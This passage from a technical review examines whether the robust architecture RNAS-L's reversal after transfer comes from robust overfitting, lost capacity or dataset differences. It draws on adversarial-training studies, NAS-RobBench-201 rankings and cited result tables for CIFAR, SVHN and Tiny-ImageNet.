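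*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) changes the training objective by giving the attacker a different loss from the defender's, based on the margin between the scores of the right and wrong classes, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies two leading suspected causes: the memorisation of particular images, and sharp loss landscapes, in which a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. It describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) adds theories based on training dynamics and on the complexity of the function the network must represent, and none of the explanations in these papers requires an architecture search.

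### Stronger attacks in training

The attack limit ε in weight training is the closest counterpart to the bound H. Raising ε or lowering H requires the network to be more robust on the available images. If a stricter requirement can make weights overfit, then the claim that a smaller H can hurt generalisation to new datasets is less surprising.

Up to the usual limit of 8/255, overfitting grows with ε. Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with limits from 0 to 10/255 and tested each network against attacks of the size it had trained on. Robust accuracy clearly declined late in training with large limits but not with small ones. Dong and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found the same pattern. Under the label-based explanation, this happens because larger attacks move more images to places where a confident label is wrong.

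Above 8/255 the trend changes. Wei and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10:

| Attack limit in training | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Share of the best accuracy lost | Similarity score, best and final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% | 25.6, 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% | 18.9, 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% | 17.5, 8.4 |

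They take this to mean that overfitting weakens under very strong attacks, because the network learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to lose. But the networks trained with larger limits also have less accuracy to lose. The loss is about the same share of the best accuracy in all three rows, so the table is only weak evidence for that interpretation.

The comparison with H also has limits. Too large an ε makes results decline on new images from the same dataset, whereas RNAS-L did better than RNAS-H on CIFAR-10's test images. Going back to an earlier checkpoint can also avoid most of the decline. The results on ε show that a stricter robustness requirement can worsen overfitting, but they don't measure transfer between datasets.

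### Large synthetic datasets and the present record

Long training stops being harmful when there is enough data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They mixed CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images, using four synthetic images for every real one. Extending training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised the smaller transformer's AutoAttack accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%. A larger one reached 75.0% after 10,000 epochs. They tested the last checkpoint each time, without early stopping.

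Researchers in this area usually count 50,000 images as one epoch, however large the dataset is, so a high epoch count does not necessarily mean that images are repeated often. In 2,000 epochs, a network would train on each synthetic image fewer than two times on average, whereas in 600 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone it trains on every image 600 times.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million synthetic images. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to predict how far this approach can go. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks had changed the image so much that its original label no longer matched it. Reaching that level with current methods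 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

As of April 2026, that network leads the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another entry, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under the standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduces this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% as the best result. The leaderboard does not list the larger transformer of Wu and colleagues, which would rank first with 74.97%.

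RNAS-L's 52.34% is far below these figures, but it is fairer to compare it with networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. RobustBench lists a much larger early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues at 53.42%. Extra data can matter far more than the choice between RNAS-H and RNAS-L. A ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%.

### Could overlong retraining explain the reversal?

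Qian and colleagues trained for 600 epochs on each dataset's own images, three times as long as Rice and colleagues did. They do not say whether they stopped early or which checkpoint they tested.

Training for too long changes the ranking of two architectures only if one loses more robust accuracy than the other. Suppose RNAS-H and RNAS-L both peaked at 30% on CIFAR-100, then lost 1.7 and 2.6 points respectively. They would finish at 28.3% and 27.4%, almost exactly the published AutoAttack results, despite their equal peaks. Rice and colleagues compared two width factors and found a slightly larger difference in points lost than the 0.9 in this example. However, one of their networks was twice as wide as the other, while RNAS-H has only about 9% more weights than RNAS-L.

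The published CIFAR-100 results are consistent with RNAS-L overfitting more than RNAS-H. RNAS-L has lower robust accuracy but slightly higher clean accuracy, and Rice and colleagues saw both measures move in those directions with long training. Overfitting explains the SVHN results less well, because RNAS-L also has lower clean accuracy there. Tiny-ImageNet is harder to judge because clean accuracy also fell when Rice and colleagues overtrained on ImageNet. Overlong training would also have to hurt RNAS-L more than RNAS-H on the new datasets without reversing RNAS-L's lead on CIFAR-10. This could happen on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have only 500 training images per class, but SVHN has more training images than CIFAR-10.

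A loss of six to eight points is also unlikely because the published accuracies are too high. If RNAS-H had lost 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, as the ResNet-18 of Dong and colleagues did, it would have peaked at about 56.4%, three points above the much larger early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. Either these small networks overfit less, or Qian and colleagues chose a good checkpoint without mentioning it. The loss was probably smaller than expected after 600 epochs, but a difference of one point between the architectures would still matter.

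Testing the last checkpoint also adds noise. For CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.39 points across the final epochs. If RNAS-H and RNAS-L varied as much, the standard error of the 0.92-point gap between them would rise from 0.63 to about 0.84 points, so the gap would be 1.1 standard errors instead of 1.5.

Proof that a network's weights overfitted would not show that its architecture did. Rice and colleagues found overfitting in every network they tested, though all were standard designs that no search had fitted to a dataset. The overfitting reduced performance on new images from the same dataset, and using an earlier checkpoint avoided most of the loss. Architecture overfitting would lower the network's peak performance on a new dataset, so choosing the right checkpoint would not remove it.

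One way to separate the two effects is to retrain both architectures several times on each target dataset, choose each run's checkpoint with held-out images, and compare those checkpoints under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) selects checkpoints this way, with a check after every epoch. (Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy suddenly collapses during training with single-step attacks.) The paper's four runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.20 points, so a few runs per architecture should keep training noise well below a gap of one point. If RNAS-H still led at the best checkpoints, overlong training could not be the main cause. If its lead appeared only later in training, the cause would be overfitting in the weights. Retraining with a large synthetic dataset would be another check,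 because the weights should then overfit very little.

Robust accuracy on the target dataset's training images would also help show whether the weights of RNAS-L overfit more. If they do, RNAS-L should do at least as well as RNAS-H on those images and fall behind only on the test images. If RNAS-L is less robust on the training images too, overfitted weights are not the main problem. The architecture would then be a poor match for the new dataset, either because the search tailored it to CIFAR-10 or because the stricter bound left it with too little capacity.

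## Could the strict constraint be removing capacity instead?

The stricter bound may have produced a network that underfits, meaning it has too little capacity (the ability to represent complicated functions) to do well even on its training images. An attack can distort only the signal that an operation passes on, so the search can lower network vulnerability by replacing convolutions with pooling, identity or zero operations. The resulting design might have enough capacity for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but too little for CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. RNAS-L would then do worse on those datasets because it underfits them, not because it overfits CIFAR-10.

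RNAS-H has about 300,000 more weights than RNAS-L, a difference of about 9%. Pooling and identity operations have no weights in a normal cell, so the difference roughly indicates how many convolutions RNAS-L could have lost. If both networks start with 36 channels, as is usual for DARTS, one 3×3 separable convolution in the normal cell adds about 350,000 weights across the 18 normal cells. Replacing one such convolution with pooling could therefore account for the whole difference. So could replacing two of them with dilated convolutions, which have about half as many weights but still extract features.

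How strongly the bound discourages convolutions also depends on how Qian and colleagues turned feature maps into distributions, which they did not report. If they divided each map by its total, weakening the whole map evenly would leave the KL divergence unchanged, so giving the zero operation a larger share would not by itself help the search meet the bound. If they used a softmax, a weaker map would give a flatter distribution and a smaller divergence, so the search could meet the bound just by weakening the signal.

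### A stronger penalty hurts narrow networks and helps wide ones

The best evidence that a strict robustness requirement needs capacity comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (not the group that trained vision transformers). They varied the width of a WideResNet, a standard image classifier with extra channels, and the strength λ of a robustness penalty in training:

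$$\text{clean loss}+\lambda\times(\text{loss under attack}-\text{clean loss})$$

Most of their experiments used TRADES, which replaces the difference in brackets with a KL divergence. The widest network had ten times as many channels as the narrowest, and roughly a hundred times as many weights. Increasing λ from 6 to 18 lowered accuracy under PGD20 on CIFAR-10 from 47.92% to 46.92% in the narrow network, but raised it from 54.23% to 56.29% in the wide one.

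To explain this, they split robustness into two parts. A network withstands an attack on an image only if it classifies the clean image correctly and the attack can't change its answer. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of images on which the attack can't change the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbation stability (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD20 (%) |
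|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 1 | 18 | 70.13 | 74.63 | 47.02 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

The stronger penalty raised stability by about five points in both networks. But it lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points in the narrow network and only 2.7 in the wide one, so the gain exceeded the loss only in the wide network. The best λ was 9 for a width factor of 1, 12 for a factor of 5 and 18 for a factor of 10. FAB and Square Attack gave the same pattern as PGD, so a failure of PGD is unlikely to explain it. The effect was much weaker in DenseNet, a different design, where PGD accuracy fell by 0.4 points in the narrow version and rose by 0.2 in the wide one.

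Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues also developed a method that tunes it on a small network, records the ratio between the two parts of the loss, and adjusts λ to keep that ratio when training a larger network. For the widest network, the method gave a λ of 16.4 and matched the result of manual tuning in 50 GPU hours instead of 192.

If H works like λ, a bound that a large network can tolerate may be too strict for a network as small as RNAS-L. But if the capacity explanation is right, a strict constraint should do more harm on harder datasets, and in the narrow WideResNet it did less. Raising λ from 6 to 18 lowered PGD accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and only 0.3 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is also limited because the λ penalty acts on the weights during the final training, whereas H acts only during the search.

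Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified network, local sensitivity to input changes has an upper limit that grows with the square root of the network's width. In their measurements, wider networks were indeed more sensitive. Higher capacity therefore tends to come with more distortion, so a cap on distortion could push a search towards less capable designs. RNAS doesn't choose the number of channels, so this could happen only through its choice of operations.

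### Where the capacity sits

*When NAS Meets Robustness* links robustness to the number of connections and convolutions. Its search space offers only a 3×3 separable convolution, identity and zero, but an edge may carry both a convolution and an identity. The researchers sampled 1,000 cells from an adversarially trained supernet, trained each for three more epochs, and measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict from a cell's connections alone whether it was among the 300 most robust or the 300 least robust. It classified 98.7% of these 600 cells correctly, and almost all its coefficients were positive, so adding nearly any connection made a cell more likely to be in the robust group.

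Robust accuracy also rose steadily with the number of convolutions. Convolutions between neighbouring nodes helped more than those that jumped over a node, especially in cells with few convolutions. A bound that removed convolutions would therefore probably reduce robustness. But denser cells in this space also tend to have more weights, so the correlation can't separate the effect of wiring from that of size.

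The researchers used these findings to build the RobNet family of networks. Enlarging RobNet-large from 6.9 to 33.4 million weights raised PGD20 accuracy by only 1.1 points, to 50.5%. The smaller RobNet-free, whose cells can differ from one another, reached 52.7% with 5.5 million weights. After retraining, it also beat RobNet-large by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100, 4.3 on SVHN and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet.

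In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that robustness depends on where a network's extra capacity is placed. They trained WideResNets, which have three stages, using all 125 combinations of five possible depths per stage. Among networks with about 20 million weights, PGD20 accuracy varied by about six points, and some of these networks beat others with more than 80 million. Removing blocks from the last stage raised robustness, but removing them from either earlier stage lowered it. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half as many weights as the standard design, which ranked 45th. *RobArch* (2023) reports a similar pattern in networks with four stages, where 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks worked best.

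An RNAS network repeats one normal cell throughout. If the stricter bound replaced a convolution in that cell, it also removed capacity from the early layers, where Huang and colleagues found capacity most useful. That could reduce robustness more than a 9% difference in weights suggests, although the same change in the last layers might help.

Robustness can also vary among networks with equal numbers of weights. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) compares 408 architectures, each with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. In most of the 20 most robust architectures, one convolution processes the output of the other.

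### Designs that lose their lead when enlarged

RNAS searches with eight cells and then builds a 20-cell network, so the search might favour a design that works best at the smaller size. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem by changing the number of channels. It measured size by the arithmetic operations needed to process one image. In a supernet with 44 initial channels, candidate designs ranged from 304 to 1,344 million operations. An ordinary search tends to pick the larger designs, even if smaller ones would do better once widened to the same size.

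The multi-shot search trains eight supernets with between 12 and 64 initial channels. It scores each design in every supernet by the average of clean and robust accuracy, then fits a curve to the scores to estimate the design's score at the size the user wants. In one example, a design found in the 24-channel supernet scored 59.4% there, while a design found by the multi-shot search scored 57.2%. With 64 channels, the first design scored 63.6% and the multi-shot design scored 64.8%, even though the multi-shot design needed fewer operations.

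Those scores come from shared supernet weights, and the advantage was smaller in finished networks. At about 2,000 million operations, the multi-shot design reached 53.6% accuracy under PGD20, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over four training runs, and a design from an ordinary search reached 53.0%. A change of size also can't explain the RNAS reversal by itself, because Qian and colleagues enlarged both designs in the same way for CIFAR-10, and RNAS-L still did better there.

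The results after transfer are more direct evidence against the idea that the strict constraint removes capacity. Each number in the names below is the target size in millions of operations. The attack limit was 8/255, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10, PGD20 (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD20 (%) | SVHN, PGD20 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
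| MSRobNet-1000 | 3.2 | 52.7 | 31.2 | 61.6 | 26.5 |
| MSRobNet-1560 | 5.3 | 53.4 | 31.7 | 57.0 | 25.9 |
| MSRobNet-2000 | 6.5 | 53.6 | 31.6 | 58.8 | Not tested |

MSRobNet-1560 does better than MSRobNet-1000 on CIFAR-10 but worse on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. This resembles the RNAS reversal, but here the larger network does worse after transfer, so lack of capacity can't be the cause. Ning and colleagues suggest that designs found on CIFAR-10 transfer less well to datasets that differ more from it. They report no spread for the transferred networks, and the Tiny-ImageNet gap is small enough to be noise.

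### Why DARTS searches drift towards skip connections

A DARTS-based search can lose capacity even without a robustness constraint, because it tends to select too many skip connections. Chu and Zhang explain in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* that, in the blend on each edge, the skip connection adds an unchanged copy of the input to the output of the convolutions. This makes the deep supernet easier to train, as in ResNet, so the skip connection's architecture parameter grows. If DARTS then picks the skip connection for the finished cell, it discards the convolution that had been doing the useful computation.

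*Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) also looks at how the supernet converges to explain why skip connections dominate. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that they can come to dominate even when they start at a disadvantage. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) describes five DARTS runs in which final networks with a larger share of skip connections had higher test error.

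The survey *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) covers several remedies. One method randomly switches off skip connections early in the search, then gradually phases this out. Another ends the search once the normal cell has two skip connections. Stopping when the validation loss becomes too sharp around α, as in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, cut the CIFAR-10 test error in search space S1 from 4.66% to 3.05%. Chu and Zhang instead add random noise with a mean of zero to the skip connection's input, which makes it less useful to the supernet. Some of their best cells had a sharp validation loss, so sharpness is not a reliable sign of a bad design.

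A strict H could strengthen this drift, because convolutions can amplify distortion and skip connections don't. But RNAS also minimises the loss on attacked images, which should favour convolutions if they make networks more robust. Qian and colleagues do not report how the mix of operations changed across the range of H. A mild shift is possible in RNAS-L, but severe drift is unlikely, because too many skip connections usually harm results on the search dataset, and RNAS-L did better there than RNAS-H.

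### Does lost capacity fit the RNAS results?

RNAS-L is smaller than RNAS-H and less robust on two datasets with many more classes than CIFAR-10, which fits the capacity explanation. But the difference in size looks too small to matter much by itself. If robust accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of weights, the growth rate within the RobNet and MSRobNet families on CIFAR-10 implies that 9% more weights would add only 0.1 to 0.2 points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a steeper rate, which would imply about half a point, but that rate is an average over very different disturbances, such as random noise and geometric masks. Both estimates are smaller than the AutoAttack gap on any of the three transfer datasets.

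In the tables of Qian and colleagues, RNAS-L also withstands AutoAttack better than RobNet-free on all three transfer datasets, although RobNet-free has 5.6 million weights. If those baseline results are sound, 3.2 million weights are not generally too few for these tasks.

Recent work also shows that the number of weights is a poor measure of usable capacity. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts adversarial training with a small network and adds channels where the existing ones seem most heavily used. On CIFAR-10, this raised PGD20 accuracy from 51.70% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 56.94%, with 21% fewer weights and almost the same computation. A version that grew into the standard ResNet-18 still reached 56.52%, so the same final architecture gained 4.8 points from a change in training, several times the gap between RNAS-H and RNAS-L. Part of these gains may come from a technique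 that smooths training, which the ordinary network did not use.

Larger networks also need enough training to benefit from their size. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing budget as the previous record holder to train a network a third of its size, and the smaller network was one point more robust under AutoAttack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

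The clean accuracy results are harder to explain by lost capacity. Within each of the WideResNet, RobNet and MSRobNet families, the smallest network had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the largest. RNAS-L is smaller than RNAS-H, but it has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and roughly the same on CIFAR-100, where underfitting should have made it less accurate. Of these three comparisons between RNAS-L and RNAS-H, only RNAS-L's lower clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fits the capacity explanation.

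Lost capacity explains the SVHN result least well. Both networks have higher clean accuracy on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, so a design with enough capacity for CIFAR-10 should also have enough for SVHN. Yet RNAS-L loses by more on SVHN than on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The doubts about the published SVHN accuracies weaken this objection, but they do not make the result evidence for lost capacity.

The strict search's success on Tiny-ImageNet is also evidence against a loss of capacity, which should have hurt performance most on the dataset with the most classes.

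But the same H need not be equally strict on two datasets. Qian and colleagues measured distortion in two networks, and for both the plotted scale extends to 1 on CIFAR-10 but only to 0.1 on CIFAR-100. A bound that forces large changes on one dataset could have little effect on another where distortion is lower. They give no such measurements for Tiny-ImageNet, whose feature maps also have four times as many positions. The strict search may have done well there because the bound rarely took effect. If so, the result is little evidence for or against either lost capacity or architecture overfitting.

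### A test with networks of equal size

The simplest test would widen RNAS-L until it has as many weights as RNAS-H. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, so about 5% more channels would be enough, for instance 37 or 38 initial channels instead of 36. Researchers would then retrain both networks on all four datasets, with the same repeated runs and choice of checkpoints as in the test for overlong retraining. Comparing the networks image by image under AutoAttack would reduce the uncertainty from the limited number of test images. If the gap after transfer disappeared, size would be the likely cause. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with equal numbers of arithmetic operations, as Ning and colleagues did, because networks with the same number of weights can need different amounts of computation.

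Doubling and quadrupling the width of both networks would make the test more informative. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a strong penalty stopped being harmful once the network was wide enough. If RNAS-L lacks capacity, its disadvantage should also shrink as both networks widen, whereas extra channels should help less if its operations suit only CIFAR-10.

Widening can't replace a missing convolution, however, so a persistent gap would not completely rule out lost capacity. For a stronger test, researchers could repeat the search at several values of H while fixing the number and type of convolutions in each cell. The search could then meet a stricter bound only by rearranging the operations. To make the bounds comparable between datasets, they could choose each H so that the same share of randomly sampled architectures, say 10%, satisfies it. If the reversal still appeared, that would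 be strong evidence against lost capacity.

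## Do robust architectures found on one dataset stay robust on others?

Robust architectures generally stay robust on other datasets. In a benchmark of 6,466 adversarially trained architectures, robustness on CIFAR-10 correlated highly with robustness on two other datasets. If rankings carried over perfectly, no architecture could overfit its search dataset. But the RNAS claim is about two good architectures only a point or two apart, and differences that small can reverse between datasets even when the correlation across thousands of networks is high. The published reports of poor transfer don't resolve this either, because most of them compare networks of very different sizes or rely on doubtful measurements.

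### A ranking of 6,466 architectures

*Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NAS-RobBench-201, a table of results from adversarially training every distinct architecture in a small, widely used search space. A cell in this space has six edges, each with one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, identity or zero. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct architectures.

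They trained each architecture on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. With three random starts per dataset, this took about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours. Each run lasted 50 epochs, so training for too long is less of a concern than in the 600-epoch runs of Qian and colleagues. Gambella and colleagues describe the benchmark in their 2026 survey as a common framework for evaluating future methods.

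To compare datasets, Wu and colleagues averaged each architecture's accuracy over several attacks, sorted the architectures by their CIFAR-10 average, and plotted their ranks on all three datasets. They call the correlation high and take it as support for searching on a small dataset. They don't report a correlation coefficient, but anyone could calculate one from the released results.

The three datasets are fairly similar, which probably helps architectures stay robust across them. ImageNet-16-120 and the CIFAR datasets all consist of photographs of objects and animals, and the benchmark includes no dataset as different as SVHN, which contains images of house numbers.

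Very weak architectures probably also raise the correlation. Wu and colleagues grouped the architectures by how many zero operations they had and tested the most robust one in each group on CIFAR-10.

| Zero operations in the cell | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5 | 48.3 |
| 1 | 79.3 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 74.6 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 53.2 | 31.9 |

A network that has lost four of its six connections will presumably do badly on any dataset. Including such architectures makes the rankings on different datasets agree more, but it doesn't show whether the best architecture on one dataset is also the best on another.

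The benchmark also tests the networks trained on CIFAR-10 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, without retraining. For 14 of the 15 corruptions at their highest severity, including blur, snow and several kinds of noise, accuracy on the corrupted images had a rank correlation of between 0.92 and 0.99 with PGD accuracy at 8/255. For altered contrast the correlation was −0.57, so the architectures that resisted attacks best tended to do worse. However, the networks generally performed poorly under severe contrast changes, so this reversal may reflect differences between poor results.

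### What a high correlation can hide

Spearman's coefficient, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of architectures and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of architecture i. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

Suppose two datasets rank all 6,466 architectures identically, except that the top m appear in reverse order on the second dataset. The coefficient is then about

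$$\rho\approx 1-2\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^3$$

Reversing the order of the top 10% lowers the coefficient only to 0.998. Reversing the top 100 lowers it only to 0.99999, even though the best architecture on one dataset is then the hundredth best on the other. Disagreement at the top would matter most, because a search tries to find the architectures there.

On CIFAR-10, the benchmark's rankings by clean and PGD accuracy have a correlation of 0.985, but Wu and colleagues note that they still differ among the best architectures. Even so, a search guided by clean accuracy found architectures only 0.1 to 0.3 points less robust than the same search guided by PGD accuracy. If rankings differed only this much between datasets, architectures found on CIFAR-10 would also be only a fraction of a point less robust on another dataset than those found by searching on it directly.

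RNAS-H and RNAS-L differ by more than that after transfer, but a high correlation still doesn't rule out their reversal. Suppose that robust accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points on each dataset, and that the correlation between datasets is 0.98. (The five points are an assumption, chosen for illustration.) If one architecture leads another by 1.8 points on the first dataset, as RNAS-L does under AutoAttack, its expected lead on the second is 0.98 × 1.8 = 1.76 points. The standard deviation of that lead is

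$$5\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1-0.98^2}\approx 1.41\text{ points}$$

About one in ten such pairs would then change places, or more than one in five if the correlation were 0.95. An imperfect correlation could therefore explain a reversal between two particular architectures, but it doesn't explain the trend across many values of H.

The released results would allow a better test, which is to compare the average accuracy on ImageNet-16-120 of the ten most robust architectures on CIFAR-10 with that of the next 90. If strong selection on CIFAR-10 leads to architecture overfitting, the top ten should do worse. This would be only indirect evidence about RNAS, because the architectures would be selected by robust accuracy rather than by feature distortion.

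### Searches that failed on CIFAR-10 itself

Wu and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare search methods on CIFAR-10. Random search picks the best of 150 architectures drawn at random. Local search repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring architecture, and regularised evolution makes small changes to good ones. The table gives averages for these three methods over 100 runs, each using 150 look-ups and guided by PGD accuracy. KNAS and NASI score networks without training them.

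| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best architecture in the benchmark | 79.4 | 48.2 |
| Local search | 79.4 | 48.1 |
| Regularised evolution | 78.9 | 47.8 |
| KNAS | 76.7 | 47.2 |
| Random search | 77.1 | 47.1 |
| NASI | 66.6 | 37.9 |
| AdvRush | 58.7 | 33.0 |
| DARTS | 33.2 | 21.3 |

Random search comes within 1.1 points of the best architecture. If every architecture is equally likely to be drawn, the best of 150 draws ranks about 43rd on average. The top 40 architectures therefore differ by only about a point, which is roughly the gap between RNAS-H and RNAS-L after transfer. Even small differences between datasets could reorder architectures this close together.

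AdvRush, a search designed for robustness, does 14 points worse than random search. Its network is about as robust as the best network with four zero operations. The DARTS network is even worse and misclassifies two thirds of the clean images. DARTS tends to choose too many skip connections, which may explain its result, but Wu and colleagues do not analyse these failures.

The comparison favours the methods that look up finished results. Adversarially training 150 architectures would take more than 11 GPU days at the benchmark's average of 1.8 GPU hours each, while an ordinary DARTS search takes about one GPU day. But the extra compute for random search doesn't explain why AdvRush and DARTS found such weak networks.

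Both methods failed on the dataset they searched on, before any transfer. If someone had retrained these architectures on CIFAR-100 and reported only those results, the low accuracy could easily have looked like architecture overfitting. RNAS-L, by contrast, beat RNAS-H on its search dataset under AutoAttack, though not under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The failure may be limited to this search space. In the larger DARTS space, where AdvRush's designers developed it, *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* reports that AdvRush reaches 52.76% accuracy under PGD20 on CIFAR-10, more than two points above DARTS. Wu and colleagues did not test RNAS, so their results don't show how it would perform in the smaller space.

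### Rankings with and without adversarial training

Some studies of transfer use ordinary training, so their rankings may not apply to adversarially trained networks. Wu and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with an earlier benchmark of the same architectures after ordinary training.

| Accuracy after ordinary training | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
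| Clean | 0.970 |
| FGSM at 8/255 | 0.937 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 0.382 |

PGD accuracy after ordinary training is the weakest predictor of PGD accuracy after adversarial training. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, point out that strong attacks reduce ordinarily trained networks to almost zero accuracy. The ranking of these networks then depends on tiny differences. Clean accuracy varies far more between architectures and is much better at identifying which ones will do well after adversarial training.

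### Searched and hand-designed networks

In *On Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether architecture alone could make networks robust, without adversarial training. They compared searched networks with hand-designed ones on four datasets and concluded that the hand-designed ones become more robust as the dataset grows or the task gets harder. The table gives the most robust network of each kind under each attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

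| Dataset | FGSM, hand-designed (%) | FGSM, searched (%) | PGD, hand-designed (%) | PGD, searched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.5 | 66.1 | 26.2 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.9 | 34.9 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet | 61.9 | 59.6 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Flowers-102 | 72.2 | 64.5 | 27.6 | 19.3 |

(The ImageNet figures count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. Flowers-102 has 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower.)

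The ranking changes between datasets only under FGSM. Under ten-step PGD, the best hand-designed network is more accurate than the best searched network on all four datasets. Its accuracy is 2.4 times as high on both CIFAR datasets and 1.6 times as high on ImageNet, so the searched networks were already weaker on CIFAR-10 and don't fall further behind in relative terms.

The Flowers-102 results don't measure transfer, because Devaguptapu and colleagues searched for new architectures on that dataset. The ImageNet results also have a problem, because ResNet-18 has 21.7% accuracy under AutoPGD but only 2.4% under PGD, even though AutoPGD is usually the stronger attack. One possible reason is that AutoPGD stops once the network's top prediction is wrong, even if the correct class remains in the top five.

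EfficientNet-B4 is also an exception to their conclusion on ImageNet. Its developers scaled it up from an architecture found by search, and it reaches 17.0% accuracy under PGD, well above the best hand-designed network.

None of the searches in this study selected for robustness. Devaguptapu and colleagues also trained networks built from random DARTS cells on CIFAR-10. These averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 7.1% to 9.8% for cells found by DARTS and two of its variants. The random cells' accuracy varied widely (a standard deviation of 4.7 points over four runs), but the result again suggests that the problem arose on CIFAR-10. Given the correlation of 0.382, these PGD results are weak evidence of how the same designs would compare after adversarial training.

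The clean accuracies are more useful as evidence of how well ordinary searches transfer. The best of the three DARTS-style networks beats the best hand-designed one by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, but trails by about 0.3 on ImageNet. The searched designs transfer well between the CIFAR datasets but lose their lead on a very different task. Size may partly explain this, since ResNet-50, which did best on ImageNet, has 25.6 million weights, far more than a typical DARTS network.

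### Two opposite conclusions about Tiny-ImageNet

DSARA and ARNAS use adversarial training both to search for a robust architecture and to retrain it. Their search space lets the cells near the output differ from the earlier ones. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) concluded that architectures found on CIFAR-10 do not transfer well to Tiny-ImageNet. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024), which has the same first author, concluded that they do.

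| Method | Network | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSARA (2022) | Searched architecture | 40.62 | 18.99 | 17.61 |
| DSARA (2022) | P-DARTS | 42.35 | 19.74 | 17.27 |
| ARNAS (2024) | Searched architecture | 54.18 | 50.00 | 21.49 |
| ARNAS (2024) | P-DARTS | 45.94 | 24.36 | 22.74 |
| Both | WideResNet-34-12 | 52.10 | 27.82 | 24.83 |

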